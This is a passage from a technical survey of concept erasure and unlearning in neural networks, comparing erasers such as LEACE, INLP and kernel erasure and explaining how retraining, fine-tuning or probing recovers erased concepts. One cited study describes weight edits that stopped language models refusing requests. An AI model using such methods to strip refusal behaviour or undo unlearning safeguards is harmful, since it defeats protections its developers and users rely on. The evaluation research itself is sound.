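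*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) goes further and argues that apparent self-repair is an artefact of deleting components. Suppose that component C adds 10 points to a score, and a later component D always subtracts 30% of whatever C adds. The score is then 7. If we delete C, the score falls to 0, so we lose 7 points instead of 10. D's contribution has risen from −3 to 0, which looks as if D had compensated for the loss of C, but D still follows the same rule.

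To test this idea, they varied the signal from the most important neurons in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost would do nothing at first and then respond suddenly, while the response of a fixed rule like D's would follow a straight line as the signal changed. They tested four language models on judging whether statements are true or false. Of the 81 downstream components that the signal could reach, 68 responded significantly in proportion to it, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted reasonably well how the components responded at strengths in between.

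This is good evidence that a fixed rule can produce apparent self-repair, but it comes from a single task with one-word answers. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood, so their results don't rule out backups elsewhere in a network.

The distinction affects how to interpret an erasure that barely changes behaviour. If a later component had always cancelled part of the concept's effect, the small change accurately measures how much the network's output depended on the concept. If a backup switched on, the small change underestimates that dependence. An evaluator can look for a backup by erasing the concept in steps, for example subtracting a quarter, then half, then three quarters of what LEACE would remove. A sudden response late in the series would suggest a backup. The self-repair studies cited here all deleted or altered heads,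 neurons or layers instead of concepts, so it is still unknown how often erasing a concept triggers a backup.

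## When someone can retrain the network

A probe has to work with the vectors it receives, but someone who can retrain the network can change those vectors. An eraser may have removed gender from the vector for a biography, but the biography still contains the word "she", so the retrained weights can compute the concept from the input again. A guarantee about the old vectors does not cover the new ones.

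The layers before the eraser matter most here. Unless something bypasses the eraser, someone who retrains only the later layers is just another nonlinear attacker. Sharma and Khattar proved that if a fixed affine eraser transmits anything to the linear heads an attacker may use, changes to the earlier layers can make the eraser transmit the concept.

Retraining can almost always bring the concept back. Anyone with labelled X-rays could also train their own tube detector from scratch. The test should therefore measure whether erasure makes the concept harder to recover, and by how much.

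A hospital that fine-tunes the network for its own scanner isn't trying to recover information about tubes, but its training may bring that information back if it helps with diagnosis. An attacker who wants the concept back will collect labels for it and train on them directly. The attacker recovers more per training step, but the hospital may train for far longer, so a test with a short attack does not show that the erasure will last through long periods of ordinary fine-tuning.

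### Why training regrows an erased concept

Fel and colleagues explain regrowth with a model simple enough to solve. A linear encoder turns the input into a vector, a fixed projection P deletes the concept's direction, and a linear head with weights w predicts the target from what is left. Training continues with P in place. Gradient descent then changes the encoder weights that read the concept in proportion to

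−(Pw) × average(error × concept)

where the error is the prediction minus the target. The first factor is the part of the head's weights that survives the projection. The second measures how far the head's errors depend on the concept.

For example, let c and b be independent and each equal to +1 or −1, and let the target be c + b. The encoder's first coordinate is c, its second is b, and the head adds the two. If we delete the second coordinate, the head predicts c, and its error is always −b. The average of error times b is therefore −1, so a training step of size 0.1 changes the first coordinate to c + 0.1b. Further steps make that coordinate proportional to c + b, and the predictions become perfect again.

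The weights that encoded b in the second coordinate never change, because the projection blocks their gradient. The network still produces the old encoding and the projection still deletes it, but training has added a new one in the direction the head already used. The new encoding starts to form at the first training step, since neither factor depends on how much of the concept is left in the vector.

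The new encoding is harder to remove because it shares its direction with the useful feature. A second linear eraser placed after the first receives only c + b, so it has to delete c along with b.

Networks with residual connections behave similarly. Fel and colleagues show that these connections carry the same training signal to every block before the eraser, so any of those blocks can restore the concept.

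If the concept would not reduce the training error, the formula's second factor is zero and this linear model does not rebuild the concept. In the DINOv2 experiment, the background predicted the type of bird perfectly during training, so the pressure to rebuild it was strong.

### Refitting the eraser during training

If a fixed eraser goes out of date, an obvious remedy is to refit it during training. Fel and colleagues tried this in the small network from the previous section, which has residual connections and one ReLU block on each side of the eraser. They trained it for 6,000 steps, refitting the eraser every K steps. They measured how much of the concept's variance a linear and a nonlinear probe could each explain (R-squared, where 1 is perfect), and the network's task accuracy just after a fresh erasure.

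| | Refit every 20 steps or more | Refit every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R-squared | 0.90 to 0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| Task accuracy after a fresh erasure | about 0.50 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it. Accuracy fell below 0.652 with slow refits because the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of the concept, and each new erasure then removed useful features along with the concept.

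With frequent refits, the linear encoding never had time to grow. A linear probe would have found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the concept's variance, and the network was still using the concept. Refitting didn't remove the nonlinear trace that the first erasure had left, so training could slowly strengthen it and teach the block above to decode it. This took longer than a linear rebuild because the decoder had to develop almost from nothing. This result comes from one training run of a toy network, so the threshold of 10 to 20 steps has no significance for other networks.

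Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained a network to compress images for transmission over a noisy channel, and refitted LEACE every five passes through the data. On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling and the concept to erase was gender. Task accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 60.7% when they fitted LEACE once, after training. In their main experiment, a nonlinear attacker identified gender 54.8% of the time, less than the 58.0% an attacker could achieve from the smile label alone.

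The gain in task accuracy is large, but the privacy result is weak evidence that refitting prevents regrowth. Even without any protection, the network leaked little, and the attacker scored 56.9%, below the 58.0% baseline. When Eid and colleagues switched off every privacy term, including LEACE, the attacker scored 55.3%, the same as with all of them on. The attack was also probably poor. An attacker who saw only the network's smile predictions scored 57.4%, higher than both of those scores, even though anyone with the full vector could have computed the same predictions.

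Refitting the eraser also requires control over the training. A developer can do it while building the network, but someone who downloads the weights can train them without refitting the eraser.

### Does an erasure survive ordinary fine-tuning?

The condition from the linear model suggests that this depends on whether training on the user's data favours the concept. Experiments on language models mostly support this. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* tested permanent weight edits that suppress or amplify a direction in a model's vectors. One edit stopped models from refusing requests and another made their answers shorter. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the new behaviour survived further training unless the training data contradicted it.

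Even where the old behaviour largely returned, less than 2% of the edit had been reversed. Training had built other pathways around it, much as in the linear model, where the old encoding stays deleted and a new one forms. Checking that the edited weights are still in place therefore doesn't test whether the erasure is durable.

Retraining on unrelated data may also restore an erased concept. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased logical clauses from small networks with directly interpretable weights, then trained the networks on other clauses. The erased clauses could still return, again mostly through weight changes in a new direction. The linear model doesn't predict this, perhaps because it has no neurons that serve several clauses.

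Most of the evidence on everyday use comes from research on social bias. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reduced a model's bias while training it on one task, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it on another task without further mitigation. The tasks were hate speech detection, toxicity detection, occupation prediction and identifying whom a pronoun refers to. They concluded that the approach was promising but that challenges remained.

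Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, disagreed. They applied three debiasing methods to seven language models. Before fine-tuning, all three methods reduced bias on tests of which sentences the models preferred. After fine-tuning, the debiased models were generally more biased than the originals when predicting occupations and judging whether one sentence implies another. They were less biased only when rating how similar two sentences are. That task had 5,700 training examples, while the other two had 251,000 and 392,700, so Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the models had less opportunity to relearn the bias from it.

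They also measured bias every 500 steps and found that it rose during fine-tuning. This rise alone doesn't show relearning, because it also occurred in models that had never been debiased. A new classification layer has to learn to classify before its decisions can be biased. It is therefore more useful to compare the debiased and original models after the same number of steps, and in some cases the debiased model was more biased even early on.

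The fine-tuning data may matter more than the starting model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) similarly found that the share of biographies in each occupation that used "she" or "her" explained more of the final bias than the model's bias before fine-tuning did. But the starting model still has an effect. Steed and colleagues report that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data did not work on pretrained models. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed bias through more than 780 saved versions of language models and found that it appeared very early in pretraining and changed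 little overall in later stages.

The best counterexample comes from *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, in which Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to unlearn associations between gender and wealth. They then used the models to predict people's salary, employment and creditworthiness from descriptions that stated their sex. Unlearning reduced the stereotypes by up to 94.9% and improved demographic parity in the predictions by up to 82%, without reducing accuracy.

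In these experiments the models were either frozen or fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA may disrupt a model less than retraining every weight, but it can still disrupt it substantially. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) measured how well edited facts survived fine-tuning in language models. In the worst case, LoRA training on unrelated questions cut the success rate of the edits from 93.23% to 50.45%.

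A developer who expects ordinary fine-tuning should therefore fine-tune copies of the erased and unerased networks on data like the user's, for the same number of steps. The developer should then compare the copies' decisions and how easily new probes can detect the concept in each.

### Measuring recovery against cost

Against someone who wants the concept back, a single accuracy figure is not informative, because it depends on how long the evaluator was prepared to train. The test should instead show how accuracy rises with cost:

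1. Decide which layers the fine-tuner may change and whether the eraser stays in place. Fit it in double precision, so that a rounding error doesn't make recovery look easier than it is.
2. Fix the budgets in advance, for example 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples, and several numbers of training steps for each. Include the first few steps.
3. Train on the concept labels and measure accuracy on held-out people at every budget.
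4. Repeat with the same data and settings from three other starting points: the unerased network, a network with a random edit of equal size in place of the eraser, and a network in which the trainable layers start from random weights.
5. Plot one curve for each starting point, with cost on the horizontal axis. Report the cost of reaching a chosen accuracy, and what the training does to the network's other abilities.

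For an open-weight release, the budget is an estimate of what an attacker is likely to use, and the developer cannot enforce it as a limit. Sharma and Khattar therefore recommend reporting how the attacker's success varies across the full range of budgets.

They ran a version of this test on ResNet-18, using six pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They froze the early layers and trained the last block, which comes before the eraser, together with a new linear head. The attacker had about 8.4 million trainable weights and 4,000 labelled images. The table shows accuracy at telling the two classes apart, averaged over three training runs for each of the six pairs.

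| Starting point | 0 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.497 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.966 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.917 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.966 |
| Random edit | 0.496 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Last block reinitialised | 0.507 | 0.794 | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After ten training steps on at most 1,280 images, the attacker had recovered most of the concept. The unerased network in the first row also starts at chance, because its head is new, and it learns equally fast. LEACE therefore did not measurably increase the training the attacker needed.

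The LEACE curve did not lag behind the unerased one, so the random edit was not needed to interpret the result. If the LEACE curve had lagged, only a delay longer than the one the random edit caused would have counted in favour of LEACE, because any edit can disrupt a network. As in the part-of-speech experiments, the random edit matched LEACE in the number of directions but not necessarily in the size of the change.

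The reinitialised block shows how much the attacker gains from the pretrained weights. It was 12.3 percentage points behind LEACE after ten steps and 0.8 points behind after 400. The early gap rules out the possibility that any block would learn the task equally quickly because it is so easy. It doesn't show that the pretrained block had kept information specific to cats and dogs, since general information about shapes and textures would also help. Separating these two explanations would require a network pretrained without the target classes, which Sharma and Khattar did not have.

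A small or noisy experiment can easily fail to find a significant difference, so they also used a stricter criterion. They decided beforehand to count curves within 0.05 of each other as equivalent, then estimated an upper bound on the largest gap. The bounds were 0.005 against the unerased network and 0.004 against the random edit.

The experiment's first measurement after the start was at step 10, so it could have missed a delay caused by LEACE that lasted only a few steps. Every attacker also had 4,000 labels, so we don't know whether LEACE would slow down someone with only 20.

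The attack also damaged the network. The accuracy of a separate head that classified the other eight kinds of image fell from about 84% to 39%. This damage would matter to someone who wanted a working model with the concept restored, but not to someone who only wanted to detect the concept.

In image generators, tracking erasure during retraining can reveal differences between methods that a single measurement misses. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used LoRA to train models on images in Van Gogh's style after the models had been edited to stop producing them. Two of the editing methods started with similar erasure scores, 99% and 92%, but after 100 steps the first had fallen to 0% and the second only to 72.5%. *Erased but Recoverable* also found that guns and other erased content could reappear after LoRA training. Neither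 result shows how quickly a model that had never seen the concept would have learned it, so some of this recovery may be ordinary learning.

### Relearning in language models

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small language models trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and disabled the top half. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of retraining on the training data raised it to 0.915. The concept tended to move to earlier layers, often to neurons that had previously responded to related words.

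The controls make it hard to say how much of this was specific to place names. In DistilBERT, performance fell about as much on names overall as on place names. In DistilGPT2, disabling random neurons did more damage than disabling the place-name neurons, and the model took longer to recover from it. The retraining data also included labelled place names, so the models could have learned the concept again from scratch.

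Withholding the test answers during retraining is a better way to detect leftover knowledge. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased knowledge of 18 topics, such as Harry Potter, from two language models. They then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs about each topic that did not contain the answers to the test questions. If a model's answers improve anyway, the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

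Suslik and colleagues suspected that earlier methods had missed knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Their method, EMBER, removes topic-related components from a few of these vectors. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 84.4% before erasure. RMU and CRISP are earlier methods that edit later parts of the network, and SNMF is a variant that Suslik and colleagues built for comparison.

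| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU looks almost perfect before relearning because its accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and adding EMBER hardly changes that score. The difference appears only after relearning. EMBER helped less on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where it reduced accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% with RMU and from 55% to 42% with CRISP.

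These figures apply to one retraining procedure. Suslik and colleagues edited only the model's input embeddings, and they acknowledge that in some models a knowledgeable attacker could restore the originals from an unedited copy at the output.

Their success also doesn't carry over directly to erasing gender or chest tubes from representations. A question about Harry Potter doesn't contain its answer, so removing the answer from the weights can force an attacker to find it elsewhere. But a biography or an X-ray already contains information about the concept, so the attacker only has to retrain the network to extract it.

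## Why published verdicts disagree and how to write one that can be compared

The same eraser can get very different results on the same data, depending on whether the classifier is refitted after erasure. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for biographies, then measured how differently a profession classifier treated men and women. The RMS gap in true-positive rates fell 58%, from 0.198 to 0.084, apparently with the classifier's original weights. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap was 0.158, only 20% below where it started.

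If these figures had appeared in separate papers, one team might have concluded that LEACE makes classifiers much fairer and the other that it hardly helps. Several published disagreements about erasure are like this.

### How to compare two papers

Start by writing down six things about each paper's test. A difference in any one of them can be enough to change the result.

| What to write down | Example of how it changes the result |
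|---|---|
| Reader | The profession classifier above, with old or refitted weights |
| Reader's training data | Barrett and colleagues' attackers could predict gender for new authors from the same collection, but mostly failed on text from elsewhere |
| Side information | In the coin example, az reveals nothing about z until the reader also knows a |
| Network and layer | After INLP, a linear classifier predicted gender from frozen BERT 52% of the time and from fine-tuned BERT 63%, although INLP had deleted twice as many directions from the fine-tuned one |
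| Loss or other measure | In the coin example, a linear rule is right 75% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5 |
| Claim | "No linear classifier can predict gender" is different from "this classifier doesn't use gender" |

The next step is to check whether either result implies the other. On the same data and loss, an erasure that passes against one family of probes also passes against any family contained in it, and an erasure that fails against one family also fails against any family that contains it. A result about a probe sometimes also covers a task classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no heads, but their theorem doesn't extend to heads with more classes.

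If neither result implies the other, both can be true. If one rules out the other, the conflict is real unless there is an ordinary explanation, such as a badly trained probe or different eraser settings.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues reported that after ten rounds of INLP on GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier could identify a word's gender only 54.4% of the time. Two years later, Ravfogel and colleagues reported in their R-LACE paper that INLP had not brought a linear classifier down to chance even after deleting 20 directions. Both experiments tested similar GloVe vectors with similar classifiers, but they ran INLP with different settings. In the 2020 experiment, INLP's own classifiers separated masculine, feminine and neutral words, so each round could delete up to three directions, and ten rounds could delete up to 30. The results don't conflict in any case, because 54.4% is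 still above chance.

### Which readers each paper tested

The table compares the readers researchers used to look for the concept with the readers the eraser is supposed to stop. One row is for TCR, from Pont and Garth's *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (October 2026). TCR trains a small neural network to edit the vectors so that a linear probe can no longer detect the concept but can still perform the task.

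| Eraser | Readers tested | Readers it is supposed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear SVM, radial-kernel SVM, small neural network | Linear classifiers |
| R-LACE | Logistic regression, radial-kernel SVM, small neural network | Linear classifiers |
| Kernel erasure | SVMs with the eraser's own kernel and with others, small neural network | Originally all nonlinear readers; after the tests, only SVMs with the same kernel |
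| LEACE | Logistic regression | All linear predictors, for any convex loss |
| TCR | Linear probes, separate linear probes for each task class, neural networks | Linear probes |
| Obliviator | Neural networks, radial-kernel SVMs | All readers |
| Nonlinear Concept Erasure | In later comparisons by other teams: linear probes and neural networks | Linear and nonlinear readers |
| MANCE | One kind of small neural network | Nonlinear readers |
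| Encoder-decoder of Simai and colleagues | Neural networks, SVM, nearest neighbours | All readers |

Comparing the INLP and LEACE rows directly could be misleading because the two methods were tested against different classifiers. After INLP, a neural network still identified the gender of words 85% of the time. LEACE reduced gender prediction from biographies to chance, but the classifier was a logistic regression, which INLP can also defeat.

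The INLP paper also reports in a footnote that a radial-kernel SVM did no better than chance on the same vectors from which the neural network recovered gender. An evaluator who had tried only the SVM would have concluded that INLP protects against nonlinear classifiers. After R-LACE deleted a single direction, both kinds of classifier scored above 90%.

### Three readers for the same vectors

Pont and Garth make comparison easier by testing several erasers against the same three readers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, and the concept to erase is whether the background is land or water. Another has biographies of surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios, and the concept is gender. They reduce all vectors to 128 dimensions before erasure.

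They measured leakage as twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so chance is 0% and perfect prediction is 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two concept groups. They tuned each eraser to preserve task performance as well as possible while keeping linear leakage below 10%, then tested the results with stronger readers. The "within class" columns use a separate linear probe for each type of bird or profession.

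| Eraser | Birds, within class | Birds, neural network | Biographies, within class | Biographies, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| INLP | 61% | 71% | 78% | 94% |
| R-LACE | 72% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| LEACE | 72% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| SPLINCE | 72% | 75% | 95% | 97% |
| Nonlinear Concept Erasure | 73% | 74% | 95% | 98% |
| Obliviator | 63% | 68% | 86% | 93% |
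| KRaM | 45% | 41% | 59% | 77% |
| TCR | 52% | 66% | 92% | 98% |

Every eraser in the table passed the linear test, but a neural network could still recover nearly all of the gender information after most of them. INLP leaked less than LEACE to both of the stronger readers, the opposite of what the careless comparison suggested. The ranking can also depend on the reader. On the bird photographs, INLP leaked less than Obliviator when measured within classes, but more when measured with the neural network.

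KRaM, the eraser from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), pushes apart the vectors of examples that share a concept value. It leaked the least, but a classifier trained on its bird vectors was right only 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for always guessing "landbird".

Pont and Garth also used TCR to separate the task from the concept before applying other erasers. On the bird photographs, adding this step before LEACE raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 14% to 74%. Leakage within classes fell from 72% to 61%, but leakage to the neural network rose from 75% to 79%, so whether the extra step improves privacy depends on which adversary measures the leakage.

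They trained their linear probes on the training set, apparently the same data they used to fit the erasers, so LEACE was bound to pass the linear test, as in the hospital example.

### Kernel erasure

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to extend R-LACE to nonlinear readers in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. The paper also appeared as *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, and *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* lists the two titles as separate works, so the same result is easy to count twice.

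A kernel measures the similarity between two vectors, and its value equals their dot product after a fixed mapping to a longer list of features. For example, the square of the dot product of two-dimensional vectors corresponds to the features x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. A linear classifier on these features is a quadratic classifier on the original vector. Deleting a direction among the features can therefore remove nonlinear information.

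The method has three steps:

1. Map each vector to 1,024 features that approximate the chosen kernel.
2. Play R-LACE's game on the features, which deletes one direction from them.
3. Train a neural network to turn each original vector into an edited vector of the same length, whose features match the erased ones as closely as possible.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe vectors for masculine and feminine words. Before erasure, SVMs with every kernel they tried identified gender more than 99% of the time. They then attacked the edited vectors, first with the kernel and settings they had used for the erasure and then with others. The table shows the attackers' average accuracy.

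| Kernel used for erasure | SVM with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial SVM, other settings | Radial SVM, other settings | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Radial | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Equal mixture of all kernels | 49% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

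The erasure hardly protected against attackers that used a different kernel or different settings. Even a polynomial SVM with different settings recovered gender almost perfectly after polynomial erasure. The last row shows that these attackers did about as well after linear erasure as after nonlinear erasure, so the nonlinear kernels added almost no protection against them.

Protection against the same kernel was also unreliable. For the polynomial, radial and Laplace kernels, accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 to 16 percentage points across settings and runs.

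Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesised that erasure with the right kernel would stop every nonlinear reader, but concluded that their results did not support this. Their explanation is that each kernel and kernel setting defines different features, so a concept deleted from one set can remain readable in another. The third step may also contribute, because there may be no vector whose features exactly match the erased ones.

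Two other tests would have made the erasure look more successful. An SVM with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% after every kind of erasure, including linear. On a test of how closely male and female names are associated with science and art, the measured bias fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel. Kernel erasure can therefore reduce stereotyped associations even when a neural network can still predict gender.

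### The argument against probes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raised a different objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They argued that a probe is a poor guide to what an eraser should delete, because it also uses task features. This can happen even if the concept has its own coordinates that predict it perfectly.

Four equally common points show how. Each has a coordinate for the concept and another for the task.

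| Concept | Concept coordinate | Task coordinate | Task coordinate after one round of INLP | Task coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| + | 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| − | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| − | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The sign of the concept coordinate always gives the right answer. A probe that uses only this coordinate has a boundary at zero, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1. But training an SVM maximizes this distance, and giving both coordinates equal weight increases it to 1.41, so the SVM learns that rule instead. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends towards the same rule if it trains for long enough.

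INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two coordinates. Suppose a fixed head reads only the task coordinate, so its scores don't depend on the concept before erasure. After erasure, it gives the first and third points the same score although their task values are opposite, and the first and fourth points different scores although their task values are the same. Its scores now depend on the concept, so INLP has made the head unfair. A second round would delete everything that is left.

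Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the task features separate the two concept groups among the points nearest the boundary. This can be true even when the task and the concept are unrelated overall, as they are in the example. They also proved, under their assumptions, a similar result for adversarial training. An encoder that still uses the concept can leave the adversary no more accurate than a clean encoder would, while giving the task classifier a wider margin, so training may select that encoder.

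### Testing erasers on a clean classifier

To test the argument on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each one only on examples with the same concept value, so the concept could not help it. They then applied INLP while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. An ideal eraser would have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

The experiments used three real datasets. In one, the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The other two were collections of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts. The experiments varied how often the task label and the concept agreed in the data used for erasure, from 50% (no association) upwards.

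On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to chance accuracy at every level of association above 50%. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Accuracy generally fell faster when the association was stronger.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. One test used a synthetic dataset in which the concept could be changed directly in the text, and the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time. At the point where task accuracy began to fall, changing the concept moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

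Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. It made no significant difference on the tweets, and it could also make a clean classifier start using the concept.

These results also show that amnesic probing can mislead, since performance fell even though the classifier had never used the concept. Deleting random directions as a control may not reveal the error, because they probably contain less task information than the directions INLP chooses.

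For datasets where nobody can change the concept in the text, Kumar and colleagues proposed a spuriousness score:

score = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|

Both accuracies are measured on the examples where the usual association between task and concept is reversed. If a clean classifier gets 80% of them right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. The score measures whether a classifier relies on the concept, so it can't be used to judge whether an attacker could find the concept.

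The proofs assume that the representation is fixed and that classifiers maximize the margin between classes, but the experiments don't depend on those assumptions. Kumar and colleagues tested only INLP and adversarial training, and conjectured that any other probe-based method would fail similarly.

### How later work responded

Belrose and colleagues accept the criticism of INLP and cite it as a reason to prefer LEACE, which uses means and covariances instead of a probe. LEACE avoids the problem in the four-point example because the average task coordinate is zero in both groups. The difference between the group means therefore lies entirely along the concept coordinate, and LEACE leaves the task coordinate unchanged.

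But LEACE can still damage a clean head if the task and the concept are associated overall, as it did in the lending example. A better probe would not prevent this, because the two groups have different average task features.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses a related problem with INLP, which shrinks the vectors with every round and can eventually reduce them to zero. The paper's eraser follows the gradients of a neural network, so it doesn't have to delete whole directions. But it still relies on a probe, so Kumar and colleagues' conjecture would apply to it.

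Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend a single projection because it changes the neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP does. But Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues also saw an improvement. INLP can therefore move vectors further from the originals and still improve them by another standard, so a claim about damage should specify the measure.

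### Disagreements that remain

Evaluations that use the same probe can still disagree about what an eraser should remove. For Kumar and colleagues, it should remove only the features that would change if the concept changed. Linear guardedness requires it to remove anything a linear predictor could use to predict the concept. Suppose the task label and the concept agree 80% of the time. An eraser that is perfect by Kumar and colleagues' standard keeps the task features, so a probe can still predict the concept with 80% accuracy. A test for guardedness would count that as a failure, but passing it would mean removing some of the task information. The choice between the two standards depends on the purpose of the erasure.

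Studies also differ on how much linear erasure reduces task accuracy. Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Pont and Garth used only surgeons and nurses, whose profession and gender are strongly associated, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 76.6%. On the bird photographs, overall accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%, but accuracy in the worst-performing group fell from 57% to 14%. LEACE changes the vectors only slightly, but even a small change can greatly reduce task accuracy.

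The hardest disagreement to resolve is about nonlinear erasure. Akbari and colleagues reported that Obliviator brought gender prediction close to chance, while Pont and Garth measured 93% leakage. Both teams used neural networks as attackers on BERT's vectors for biographies. The most likely explanation is that Pont and Garth chose settings that preserved the task once the erasure passed the linear test, so they had no reason to run Obliviator for as long as nonlinear erasure requires. They also used only two professions and fewer dimensions. Testing whether the results really conflict would require running Obliviator to its developers' stopping point on Pont and Garth's vectors and using both teams' attackers.

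### A result that others can compare

Much of this detective work would be unnecessary if papers reported each result in a sentence like this:

> We fitted [eraser and settings] on [data] at [network and layer]. We trained [reader] on [number and source of labelled examples] and gave it [side information]. After erasure, the reader predicted [concept] on [test data] with [measure and result], compared with [result before erasure] and [baseline].

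The audit of chest X-rays shows the difference it makes. A bad report might be:

> LEACE removed information about chest tubes from the embeddings (AUROC 0.50).

The figure is correct, but it comes from a linear probe trained and tested on the eraser's fitting data. A good report on the same embeddings would be:

> After LEACE was applied to RAD-DINO embeddings, a classifier predicted chest tubes in new patients with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.870 before erasure and 0.5 for the diagnosis alone. The classifier was a logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data. It was trained on about 3,000 labelled images from the same hospital and was given each patient's diagnosis. LEACE was fitted on embeddings of other patients.

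A second sentence should name any readers in the threat model that the evaluators did not test. Here it might be "We did not test attackers who have a copy of the eraser or more than 3,000 labelled images." A custodian whose recipients include a large hospital network would then know that the file needs a further test before release.
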